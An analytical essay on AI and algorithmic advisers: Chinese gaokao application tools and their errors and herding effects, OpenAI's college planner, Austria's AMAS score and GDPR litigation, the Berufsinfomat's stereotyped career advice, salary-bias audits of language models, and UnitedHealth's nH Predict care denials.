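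In June 2026, three reporters for a Hunan news site tested the main AI advisers on an invented candidate who scored 580 points and ranked 30,013th in the province. They reported in *AI当高考志愿填报“参谋”，靠得住吗？* ("Is AI reliable as an adviser on gaokao applications?") that all the advisers built lists in much the same way (Liu, Li and Zhou, 2026). Because exams vary in difficulty from year to year, an adviser relies more on the candidate's rank than her score, comparing it with the lowest rank each programme admitted in recent years. It removes or flags programmes whose subject or health requirements she doesn't meet, and sorts the rest into reach, match and safe bands. For this candidate, a programme whose lowest admitted rank last year was 25,000 might be a reach, 32,000 a match, and 40,000 safe. Her preferences for cities, subjects and fees then help settle the order. The whole report took less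 than three minutes to produce.

### Who offers the advice, and how many people use it

The internet companies Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all opened free college-application services around 10 June, according to the Global Times report *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026). Three days later, the education ministry relaunched its own free service, Sunshine Gaokao, which covers 31 provincial-level regions.

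The most quoted measure of their use is a forecast by the market researcher iiMedia that such tools would have more than 92 million users in 2026, about seven for every registered candidate. Parents and other relatives could account for some of the difference, but it seems more likely that the figure counts uses rather than people, as its unit does in the Chinese version in the Hunan reporters' article. iiMedia also found that 78.4 per cent of candidates had used AI to look up universities or draw up a list, and that more than 60 per cent of parents treated AI recommendations as a key reference. If the 78.4 per cent held for everyone registered, about 10 million candidates would have used AI in this way. This is plausible, since Xinhua cites media reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's assistant on a single day in June 2025.

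The strongest argument for these advisers is that they help families who can't afford a human consultant. He Huifeng's *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (2026) describes how Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou, used several chatbots to help his son, who grew up in Shanxi, in the north. Many middle-class families hire consultants, some of whom charge thousands of yuan or more, but Zhang Qi couldn't afford one. "Before, we only knew about universities near home," he said. The chatbots showed him which universities across the country his son could get into with his score, perhaps even one in Shenzhen, where the boy dreamed of studying. Zhang Qi thought the chatbots were worse than a human consultant but still a great help.

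For his son, the advice had the opposite effect to the compression Ji feared, at least at first, and by Raz's measure his range of options improved. But a family that can't afford a consultant has no consultant to check the AI's list.

### Errors in the lists

The Hunan reporters found a different weakness in each of the four main advisers.

| Adviser | What it offered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
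| Baidu | Showed where past applicants with the same score had gone; asked about preferred cities and family resources | Linked the free report to a consultation costing 985 yuan |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Gave campuses and health restrictions; flagged programmes with no admissions history | Four of its nine reach options were in agriculture or forestry |
| Tencent's Yuanbao | Produced two lists, one putting the university first and one the subject | Left some entries blank; gave one cut-off five points too low |
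| Education ministry | Had no adverts or paid services; marked risk by colour; used official employment records | Suggested few reach options; couldn't compare lists side by side |

Yuanbao gave 585 as last year's cut-off for urban planning at Central South University, but the university's website gave 590. A candidate with 587 points would have thought she was two points above the cut-off when she was three below it. The university also listed the programme under a national scheme that reserves places for pupils from poor areas, so most candidates could not have applied.

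The reporters then tried a less common case, a calligraphy candidate, who is subject to separate admissions rules. Qwen responded that it didn't cover the early round for arts candidates. Baidu's assistant produced an ordinary list that didn't account for calligraphy. Qwen's response was less helpful but much safer, because the user knew she had to look elsewhere. For the main candidate, general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek produced thin lists, often without admission ranks or restrictions, which is a problem for parents who rely on them as Zhang Qi did.

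The reporters recommend using several tools and treating the ministry's as the final check. Comparing tools will catch some errors, such as a mistyped cut-off, but it gives less protection than it seems to because the reporters also found that the free tools rely on similar data and methods. If three tools rate a programme safe based on the same cut-off from last year, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. The reporters also argue that the ministry's tool stops AI "hallucinations" at the source because it is linked to the official database. This praise should be treated with some caution, since one candidate's results can't establish the claim and the reporters' site belongs to Hunan's official newspaper group.

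### Safe choices and employable ones

A list can also mislead when every entry is correct. All the specialist tools highlighted computing, AI and other subjects that they rated highly for jobs. Employment is a reasonable concern, and a driver's son may have more reason to care about it than a banker's. But it is only one possible purpose of a degree, and highlighting these subjects makes it the starting point for every applicant.

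The label also reflects older choices than it appears to, because the ministry's tool uses three years of graduate employment records. If these cover people who graduated between 2023 and 2025, most of them chose their degrees between 2019 and 2021. An applicant who uses the label to choose a four-year degree starting in 2026 will look for work in 2030. The student in Ji's story who picked computer science made this kind of choice.

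Qwen's suggestions leaned in a different direction, with four options in agriculture and forestry. The reporters had entered no interests, so the tool matched programmes to the score alone. These options probably appeared because less popular subjects at well-regarded universities tend to have lower cut-offs. A student might love forestry, but she ought to know that the tool suggested it because of her score.

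"Safe" is also a judgement about risk, like the cut points in New York. The ministry's list had few reach programmes. Under China's rules, putting a reach at the top of the list usually does very little harm, because the computer moves on to the next entry if the programme is full. Having enough realistic entries lower down protects the applicant. A list with few reaches therefore gives up chances of a better place for little extra protection, unless the candidate has run out of entries or might be affected by the problem with programme groups. The ministry has a reason to be cautious that an applicant may not share, because the public notices when a student misses every place but not when a student could have done better.

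### What officials have warned about

Xinhua reports that on 2 June 2026 the education ministry warned families about false advertising, particularly claims that AI could predict the exam questions. The warning did not cover the choice of university after the exam, but state media gave advice on that. People's Daily Online republished *AI不应做高考志愿填报“决策者”* (2026), an article from the official *Science and Technology Daily* whose headline means that AI should not be the "decision-maker" in university applications. On another state news site, Yan (2026) warned in *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* that blindly relying on a one-click list could leave a candidate with no place.

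These warnings to families don't require a company to show where a cut-off came from or to disclose a paid link. Telling an applicant not to let AI decide also helps little when she has a few days to choose among thousands of programmes and no other adviser. The ministry's free service probably helps her more, because it gives her official records to compare with a company's list.

### When everyone gets the same good advice

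Last year's cut-off depends on how many people applied last year. If an adviser uses that cut-off to send more people to the same programme this year, the cut-off will change.

Suppose a programme has 100 places, and only the 4,000 applicants ranked between 26,001 and 30,000 want it. Last year 100 of them put it first, and the last place went to the applicant ranked 30,000th. This year the AI advisers show it to all 4,000 as a good match, and 800 put it first, spread evenly through the range. That makes one applicant in every five ranks, so the 100 places run out after 500 ranks, and the new cut-off is 26,500.

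Lin is ranked 27,000th, 3,000 ranks better than last year's cut-off, but she and 699 others miss out on a place. If all 800 applicants list the same four programmes next, each with 100 places and no other applicants, 400 more get in and 300 get into none of the five. The adviser gave Lin an accurate cut-off from last year, and it would have been a good guide if only a few people had been using it.

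The number of university places hasn't changed, so some applicants gain. The programmes the 800 would otherwise have chosen are now easier to enter, and someone who ignored the advice may get in with a surprisingly low rank. Next year, the advisers will treat Lin's programme as a reach for people like her and recommend the ones that were easy to enter this year, so applicants may crowd into those instead. Chinese families already talk about "big and small years", in which a programme's cut-off alternately rises and falls. Printed guides and human consultants also work from old cut-offs, so AI didn't create this problem, but it could make it worse by giving millions of people similar lists in the same week.

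Experts quoted in CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) warned of a surge in similar applications, and the Hunan reporters warned that a programme that was safe last year could be out of reach this year. These warnings don't establish that AI has caused either effect. A researcher could test this by checking whether cut-offs have varied more since 2025 at the programmes the tools recommend most than at similar programmes they rarely mention.

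An adviser with millions of users could reduce the herding by counting how many of them already have each programme on their draft lists. But each company sees only its own users' lists, and only the provincial exam authority sees everyone's. For years, Inner Mongolia let applicants see where they ranked among the others who had chosen a programme, and change their choice before the deadline. A company could instead spread people out by giving Lin and an identical applicant different lists. That might be better for applicants as a group, but someone ought to tell Lin that her advice is partly designed to keep her from competing with other applicants.

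### Do better forecasts change choices or results?

Two experiments that predate current AI advisers suggest that information about admission chances can help. The education economist Xiaoyang Ye ran one with more than 30,000 students in Ningxia, a poor region of north-west China, and described it in *Improving College Choice in Centralized Admissions*. Some students received a guidebook on how to predict their admission chances and build an application list, and some also attended a workshop at school. Those who used the help applied more effectively and got into academically stronger universities, by a modest margin, but their preferences among universities and subjects did not change.

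*Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor, Neilson and colleagues, 2022) examines warnings to families in Chile who were applying to schools, not universities. The application platform warned families while applications were still open if it predicted a risk of more than 30 per cent that their child would get none of the schools on their list. About 22 per cent of the families with risky lists responded by adding schools. Their risk of ending up without a place fell by 58 per cent, and their children enrolled in schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more.

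In each case, the family still decided what it wanted. Ye taught a method, and the Chilean platform warned of a risk without naming a school that would solve it. These results don't show that an AI adviser that writes the whole list would work as well or interfere as little. Trials of general chatbots' advice on other decisions don't show this either, because the people in them usually aren't competing for the same places. Some of the gains in Ningxia may also have come from taking places that other applicants would have won, and those gains would shrink if everyone had the same help.

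### ChatGPT's college planner

American applicants, by contrast, must deal with each college's own requirements, deadlines and financial aid forms, and no single exam score decides admission. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced a College Planner, which it presented as a way to manage applications. The planner is for ChatGPT for Teens, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI automatically applies to accounts it identifies as under 18. It was not yet available three days later, but by 2 December a Tom's Guide headline, *ChatGPT just got a free college planning tool*, implied that it had launched.

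Digital Matters' *ChatGPT College Planner* (2026), a guide for college marketing teams, describes the planner in more detail. It is for pupils in the last three years of high school who plan to attend a four-year college. It combines the requirements, deadlines, tasks and aid steps for each college on a pupil's list into one plan. Pupils can mark what they have done, see what comes next and ask what a requirement means. The planner also helps them look for scholarships and application fee waivers, which Revell (2026), in *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens*, lists among its main functions. OpenAI intends it to help without taking over "the personal work of figuring out where they want to apply".

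Reminding pupils of deadlines is a much more modest kind of steering than writing them a list of universities. A pupil who forgets an aid deadline may miss out on a college she could otherwise have afforded, and a reminder protects a choice she has already made. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *ChatGPT ganha ferramenta para ajudar adolescentes a escolher a faculdade* (2026), OpenAI wants families to have such help whatever their finances, and wants it to complement counsellors and parents. The company is also funding College Advising Corps, a charity that places human advisers in poorly resourced schools.

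However, a pupil can easily cross this boundary. She can ask ordinary ChatGPT where to apply, add its suggestions to her list, and open the planner, and she may experience all of this as one conversation with one adviser. OpenAI has not said whether the planner itself ranks or suggests colleges, where its deadlines come from, how often it checks them, or whether a college can correct a mistake. Digital Matters also notes that a site that blocks OpenAI's search crawler won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, so a college could be missing from a pupil's suggestions because of a technical setting unrelated to her.

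The planner must store at least a pupil's list and her progress, but ChatGPT as a whole may remember much more. Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, reports that since a change in June ChatGPT has built a profile that can include things the user never typed, and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. It is unclear whether the planner uses this profile. If it does, a pupil's remark about money at fifteen could affect which scholarships or colleges she hears about at seventeen, and she would have no record to check.

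Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and study hours, change some settings, and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). They can also turn off memory, as BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* explains, but they can't read private chats, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts.

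Keeping parents out of the chats is probably right, because a girl whose father has decided she should study law needs somewhere to ask about philosophy. But a parent who will help pay for the degree may then see a finished list of colleges without knowing how it was made, whereas a human counsellor could explain it to both parent and pupil. The simplest remedy would be a summary that the pupil can choose to share, showing each college, who first suggested it and why.

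### How many applicants say AI changed their choice

*Teachable Moments* (Harris, 2026) cites a US survey of more than 5,000 students in which about half said they used AI to choose a college. The survey came from EAB, which sells universities the Navigate software. *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reports research in which AI had influenced the university decisions of nearly a quarter of international school students.

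The two figures come from different groups, so they don't show that AI influences half of those who use it. They also measure different things, since a student who asks a chatbot about accommodation is using AI even if the answer doesn't lead her to drop a college. The quarter counted as influenced may also include students who only became more confident in a choice they had already made.

People may also misjudge what influenced their choice. An applicant who has read forty lists with computing near the top may believe that she thought of it herself. She may also blame AI for a worry that has other sources. Heads of international schools told Seith that pupils were increasingly anxious about "useless degrees" that might not lead to jobs because of AI, and a pupil could pick up that fear from a newspaper or an uncle.

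### Whose goals the adviser serves

Baidu may want an applicant to find a degree that suits her, but it also gains if she pays 985 yuan for a consultation. The link to the consultation was in plain view, and a frightened family may be glad of it. The concern is that a company with something to sell has less reason to make its free report complete or reassuring. The ministry sells nothing, but it is responsible for the whole admissions system. OpenAI charges nothing extra for its planner, and presumably hopes that a pupil who organises her applications in ChatGPT will still be using it at university. Colleges have an interest too, and guides like Digital Matters' already advise them to check how ChatGPT describes them to students.

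An applicant couldn't tell if an adviser had moved a university up her list for money, though none of this shows that any adviser has. She can check a cut-off against the university's own site and notice an advert or a price. She can also run the adviser with and without her interests filled in to see how much they change the list. But if it always puts the same one of two equally suitable universities first, every fact it shows her may still be true, and she can't see other applicants' lists to notice the pattern.

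Someone who could compare many lists would have a better chance of finding out. The Hunan reporters learned a good deal from one invented candidate and a calligrapher. A regulator could submit thousands of invented candidates with the same rank but different interests, family incomes and home towns. It could then identify which universities appear more often than their records justify and publish the result before the scores come out.

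## Austria's employment service: a job-prospects score and a career chatbot

A jobseeker has less freedom to ignore a public employment service than a Chinese applicant has to ignore an AI adviser's lists, because the service may decide whether to pay for the jobseeker's retraining. Austria's service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), has built two tools that steer people looking for work. One gave AMS advisers a score for each jobseeker's chances of finding work. It was in legal dispute for five years and never came into general use. The other is a chatbot that suggests occupations to anyone who asks. It went online in January 2024 and is still running.

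### How the score worked

The AMS began developing the score, known as AMAS, in 2016. It estimated a jobseeker's probability of being in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. Like the New York colleges' formulas, it was a regression. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), lists ten inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional job market, and how long the AMS had handled the person's case.

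Some of the formula's inputs were crude. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site that published a detailed account of the litigation, the formula had only three levels of education (compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship or a school-leaving diploma), with no separate level for a university degree. It also left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing, all of which an adviser might learn about in a ten-minute conversation.

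The score put each jobseeker into one of three groups, and the AMS planned different support for each.

| Prospects | Planned support |
|---|---|
| High | Help focused on finding a job quickly |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to all services and the most funding |
| Low | 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* why the AMS wanted to focus on the middle group. People with high prospects would probably find work on their own, and people with very low prospects might not find it even with help, so money spent on those in between seemed most likely to make a difference.

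This is a reasonable aim, but it requires knowing how much a course would improve a person's chance of success. As in New York, the score predicted only the chance itself. A jobseeker with a 20 per cent chance might reach 45 per cent after a long training course, while one with a 50 per cent chance might reach only 55 per cent. The AMS would then have kept the expensive course from the first jobseeker, who stood to gain more from it.

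Critics objected most to the formula's use of sex as a factor. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco report that it deducted points for being female, so a woman could end up in a group with less support for that reason alone. The social affairs ministry replied that the model was meant to reflect people's chances "as realistically as possible".

The deduction can help or harm a woman, depending on her score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut points are 65 and 25 per cent and that being female lowers a score by three percentage points. A man who scores 66 goes into the high group, while a woman with the same record scores 63 and goes into the medium group, where she gets more help than he does. But if the man scores 27, the woman scores 24, and only he can get the expensive training. The women the deduction harms are therefore ones who already have poor prospects.

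The ministry's reply doesn't answer this objection. If employers avoid hiring women with young children, an accurate forecast will reflect that. If an employment service then withholds training because of these women's low scores, it adds a second disadvantage to the first. The service could just as well treat a low score caused by discrimination as a reason to spend more.

### The ban and Article 22

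The AMS planned to make the score compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the score from that date unless the AMS had a proper legal basis by then. The authority argued that the score created new information about a person, and that no Austrian law specifically allowed this. It also argued that the score amounted to an automated decision. Advisers made the final decision, but only under internal guidelines that nobody outside the AMS could enforce, and some might simply accept the score.

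The argument about automated decisions is based on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

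Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that this is now a prohibition in principle, although lawyers used to disagree about it. An institution can therefore be breaking the rule even if nobody complains, which matters for jobseekers who don't know that a score exists.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an institution could seemingly avoid it by having a human approve every result. In December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It found that the law governing the AMS already allowed this use of jobseekers' data, and that Article 22 didn't apply because advisers made the final decision. The authority had warned that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court answered that this would be misuse, which was a separate question from whether the system was lawful.

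### SCHUFA and the return to court

Three years later, a case about a loan undermined the court's reasoning about Article 22. A bank had refused to lend to a German consumer because SCHUFA, a credit bureau, had given her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the bureau answered only in general terms, citing trade secrets. On 7 December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

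The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer might never get an explanation, because the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did know, wouldn't have made a decision.

Two weeks later, the Supreme Administrative Court applied this test to the AMS and overturned the 2020 ruling. It held that the advisers' final say did not rule out an automated decision, because the bank in the earlier case had also had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that advisers didn't rely on the score alone, but the score could still largely determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court had not established what else advisers would consider or how much weight they would give it, so the judges sent the case back. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the judgment as classifying AMAS as an automated decision, but the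 judges left that open until the lower court had found the facts.

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, the court relied on several safeguards. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker before assessing their prospects, and could see a detailed explanation of the score. The software could not reverse an adviser's correction. Each regional office had someone to check implausible scores, and an ombudsman for complaints. The AMS also tracked corrections so that it could intervene if an adviser accepted every score. The court found that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score.

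NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation on AI in public administration, adds that advisers were supposed to treat the score as a second opinion, discuss it with the jobseeker and record any disagreement. A jobseeker whose adviser did this would have known more about her score than Georgia State's students knew about theirs.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The victory made little practical difference to the AMS. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the ban had forced the AMS to delete its data and development work in autumn 2020, destroying nearly all of the roughly €2.5 million invested. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said it would not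 revive the project and that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of a regression.

### Would advisers have overruled the score?

Most of the safeguards were rules about what advisers should do. AMAS never became compulsory, so nobody could observe across the whole service whether advisers would have relied heavily on the score, and the evidence on this is indirect.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own discretion. According to PPC Land, the court rejected this argument because the AMS had given advisers clear guidelines and set up controls on how they used the score. But a busy adviser may not follow the guidelines, however clear they are.

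In the SCHUFA case, lenders were free to disagree with a poor score but almost never did. AMS advisers might have been more independent, since they had to interview each jobseeker and could learn things the score left out. Georgia State's advisers often seem to have acted on such information, though that doesn't show how often they would have overruled a score.

But the group that the score assigned stood unless the adviser corrected it. An adviser who follows the score is also much harder to blame. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco mention that an official may be held liable for departing from a recommendation that later turns out to have been right.

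However, a low rate of corrections doesn't prove that officials defer to a score, because they may agree with it. Suppose an adviser corrects the score for 5 of 100 jobseekers. If she would have put 6 of the 100 in a different group without seeing the score, it changed one decision, and if she would have moved 25, it changed 20. The AMS's monitoring would have recorded five corrections in both cases, although the score had much influence on her only in the second. An office could tell the difference by having a sample of advisers write down their own assessments before they see the score. A court applying the SCHUFA test would learn more from a few hundred such cases than from a training manual.

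### The Berufsinfomat

The AMS's chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, uses the technology behind ChatGPT to answer questions about occupations and training. It does not assign anyone to a group. According to the OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025), an entry in a register of public AI projects, anyone with internet access can use the chatbot in several languages, whereas the same information was previously spread over three databases in German. This is a real improvement for people who have just arrived in Austria.

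Within days of the launch, users were posting stereotyped answers from the chatbot. Three members of parliament collected some of them in a formal question to the labour minister on 11 January 2024 (Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits, in *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*). In one pair of answers, a woman and a man had each said they had a child and had completed two apprenticeships, and asked which occupations would suit them. The chatbot suggested special-needs teaching, social work with children and massage to the woman, and mechatronics, electrical engineering, warehouse logistics and food sales to the man.

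The chatbot justified its suggestions to the woman by saying they reflected her interest in working with people and children, although she had mentioned no interests. A user who is unsure what she wants could easily take this as an insight into herself. In other examples, the chatbot steered a gay man towards fashion, photography and design, and told a person with HIV about assistive technology and barrier-free workplaces.

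A handful of screenshots can't show how often this happened, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and people post the worst answers. But in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort*, an interview the AMS published in June 2026, Mader, who runs the service's careers information, acknowledges that the chatbot matched people to occupations by stereotype. Mader explains that the AMS designed it to answer mainly from the service's own databases but couldn't entirely stop it from drawing on the model's general knowledge.

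The AMS promised changes after the criticism in 2024. According to the OECD's register, the only major update by July 2025 was a new design and improvements to reduce gender bias. AMS staff now meet monthly to discuss the chatbot's content and review negative feedback. The AMS has kept the chatbot away from legal questions and benefits from the start. Its careers counsellors also use the chatbot to prepare for consultations, so a jobseeker may get one of its suggestions from a counsellor without knowing where it came from.

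Negative feedback will catch an absurd answer, such as suggesting a screen reader to someone who can see, but is much less likely to catch a plausible one. A mother who reads that she might enjoy teaching has no reason to complain unless she knows that a father with the same training was told about electrical engineering.

### Audits of salary and career advice

Researchers can find such differences by sending a model the same question many times and changing only who is asking. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) used this method to test salary advice in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They told four models that the user was applying for a junior or senior specialist post in Denver, in one of five fields, and asked what salary to request. Some versions said the user was male or female, and others gave an ethnicity or described the user as an expatriate, migrant or refugee. They asked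 each version 30 times and allowed only a dollar figure in reply.

The models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men for the same job. Of 400 comparisons between two kinds of user, 111 (27.8 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between women and men, so the 27.8 per cent doesn't measure how often the models treated the sexes differently. When traits were combined, a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

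The prompts were artificial, since few people asking about pay state their sex first and insist on only a number in reply. They were in English and covered one American city, and the models are now old. A newer and much larger audit addressed some of these limits.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, began with 6,000 open-ended questions based on those that professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. They then put 80,000 structured queries to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Only a first name and pronouns indicated the candidate's sex in these queries, while qualifications, experience and occupation stayed the same. The models recommended a target salary and ranked 25 things to negotiate for.

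All four models recommended lower salaries for women. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama to $15,915 with Claude, so an average would mean little. Even with the smallest gap, the woman would earn about $18,000 less over ten years if employers paid what each candidate asked for and raised it by 3 per cent a year.

The models also gave women and men different priorities. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly each item suggested a caregiver or a breadwinner. The models' rankings followed these ratings closely, although no candidate had mentioned a family.

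Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about her wishes is discrimination. They say this holds even if women on average do care more about flexibility, which is one defence of the models. A good human adviser who knew only a client's name would ask her what she wanted before ranking parental leave above shares.

A preference for flexibility also wouldn't explain why a woman should ask for less money. The models might have learned, correctly, that employers pay women less, which would make a lower request realistic in the sense the Austrian ministry meant when it defended its score. But a salary request is also an opening bid, so if a woman asks for less because a model predicts she will get less, the advice helps make the prediction come true.

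The audit measured the advice but not how people acted on it. A woman might ignore the suggested salary, or ask for more than she would have without advice. The audit also used candidate names that Americans associate with white people, and models that were smaller or older than the strongest now available. Still, the gap in salary advice was in the same direction in every model tested.

An operator can partly remedy this bias by changing its instructions to the model. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), researchers had a model write career essays about women and men under biased or neutral instructions. Under biased instructions, 74 per cent of essays recommended an occupation that matched the stereotype for the person's sex, compared with 35 per cent under neutral ones. But even under neutral instructions, the model tended to recommend stereotypically male occupations to everyone. Treating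 women and men alike is fairer than what the Berufsinfomat did in 2024, but it can still push everyone towards the same few careers.

### What protection chatbot users had

Article 22 would have done very little to help the mother who asked the Berufsinfomat for ideas. The European Court of Justice extended the law to scores that strongly influence someone else's decision about a person, but the AMS made no decision about her, and only she might have relied heavily on the answer. Equality law might still apply, and the members of parliament argued that some answers conflicted with Austria's bans on discrimination. The EU's AI Act adds further rules. In practice, users' main protection was bad publicity and the AMS's willingness to respond to it.

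Some of this difference is justified. The score would have affected access to training that a jobseeker couldn't otherwise afford, and she couldn't have refused to be placed in a group. On Pettit's view, an office with that power needs an outside check even if its advisers are kind. The chatbot is optional, and a jobseeker can close it and call a counsellor.

But freedom to ignore advice protects only people who can tell that something is wrong with it. The score's use of sex was public, so critics could object to it before the system became compulsory. The chatbot's answers varied with details such as a name or the mention of a child, and users could not have learned from a list of inputs how those details changed the answers. A young woman who never considers electrical engineering may lose as much as one who can't get a training grant, but she has no decision to appeal against. If she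 later ends up in a job she didn't really choose, she is unlikely to connect that to the chatbot.

Extending Article 22 to every career suggestion would be excessive, since people shouldn't need a legal exception to ask a chatbot about jobs. The law could instead require public services to test their advice as Born and colleagues did. The AMS could add this to its monthly meetings by sending the chatbot several hundred pairs of questions that differ only in the person's sex, nationality or family situation, and publishing how the suggested occupations differ. It could also have the chatbot ask what a person enjoys and is good at before suggesting any jobs, so that it would rely less on assumptions based on her having a child.

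## Algorithms that set the course of medical care

A jobseeker who distrusts the Berufsinfomat can close it, but a nursing home patient whose insurer decides she is ready to leave must pay for her own care or go without. In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin who lived alone, was recovering from a shattered shoulder. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her case in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

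Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Walter had Medicare Advantage, a version that private insurers run with public money. Her insurer had hired naviHealth, the company that makes nH Predict, to manage its members' nursing-home care. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

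### What nH Predict estimates

The tool takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and looks for similar people in a database of six million patients. From their records, it estimates how long she will need to stay and when she can leave. UnitedHealth Group says in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that the tool's report also covers how much function she may regain, her risk of returning to hospital, and where similar patients went next.

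This estimate helps families plan. If they know roughly when a patient will come home, they can fit a handrail and arrange help. But it can't show that a particular patient is ready to leave. If 16.6 days was about the midpoint for patients like Walter, about half of them stayed longer. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on the estimated day could cut off up to half of them too early, even if the estimate was perfectly accurate.

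The length of past stays depended on who was paying as well as on how quickly patients healed. Ross and Herman explain that nursing homes used to make large profits by keeping patients for as long as possible, which would make estimates based on those stays too long. Later estimates could be too short. If insurers stop paying on the predicted day and these shorter stays enter the database, the records will seem to confirm the predictions. As of March 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs.

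### From an estimate to a refusal

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict plays no part in refusing care. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for nursing-home care. At a review, the coordinator can approve a longer stay or refer the case to one of about 122 doctors who serve as medical directors. Only these doctors can refuse coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

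Even on this account, the tool has some influence, because a patient with a short estimate may face a review sooner. That does no harm if the medical directors judge every case on its merits, and an early review may help a patient who would be better off at home.

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* say the medical directors were not independent. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow it. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until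 he died.

KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises an earlier STAT report of similar pressure, which found that the company pushed medical staff to end payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm. According to Potter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

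For Walter, 1 per cent of the estimate would have been four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages across many patients. It could still distort decisions about individuals, because a coordinator who let one patient stay ten days beyond the estimate would need others to leave early to bring the average back down.

Walter's records are also evidence against the claim that medical directors didn't rely on the tool. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. But UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and Walter's insurer was a different company, Security Health Plan.

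After Dolores Millam broke her leg, her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the nH Predict algorithm estimated a stay of 15 days. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying a couple of days after the estimated end date, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show how the company reached its decision.

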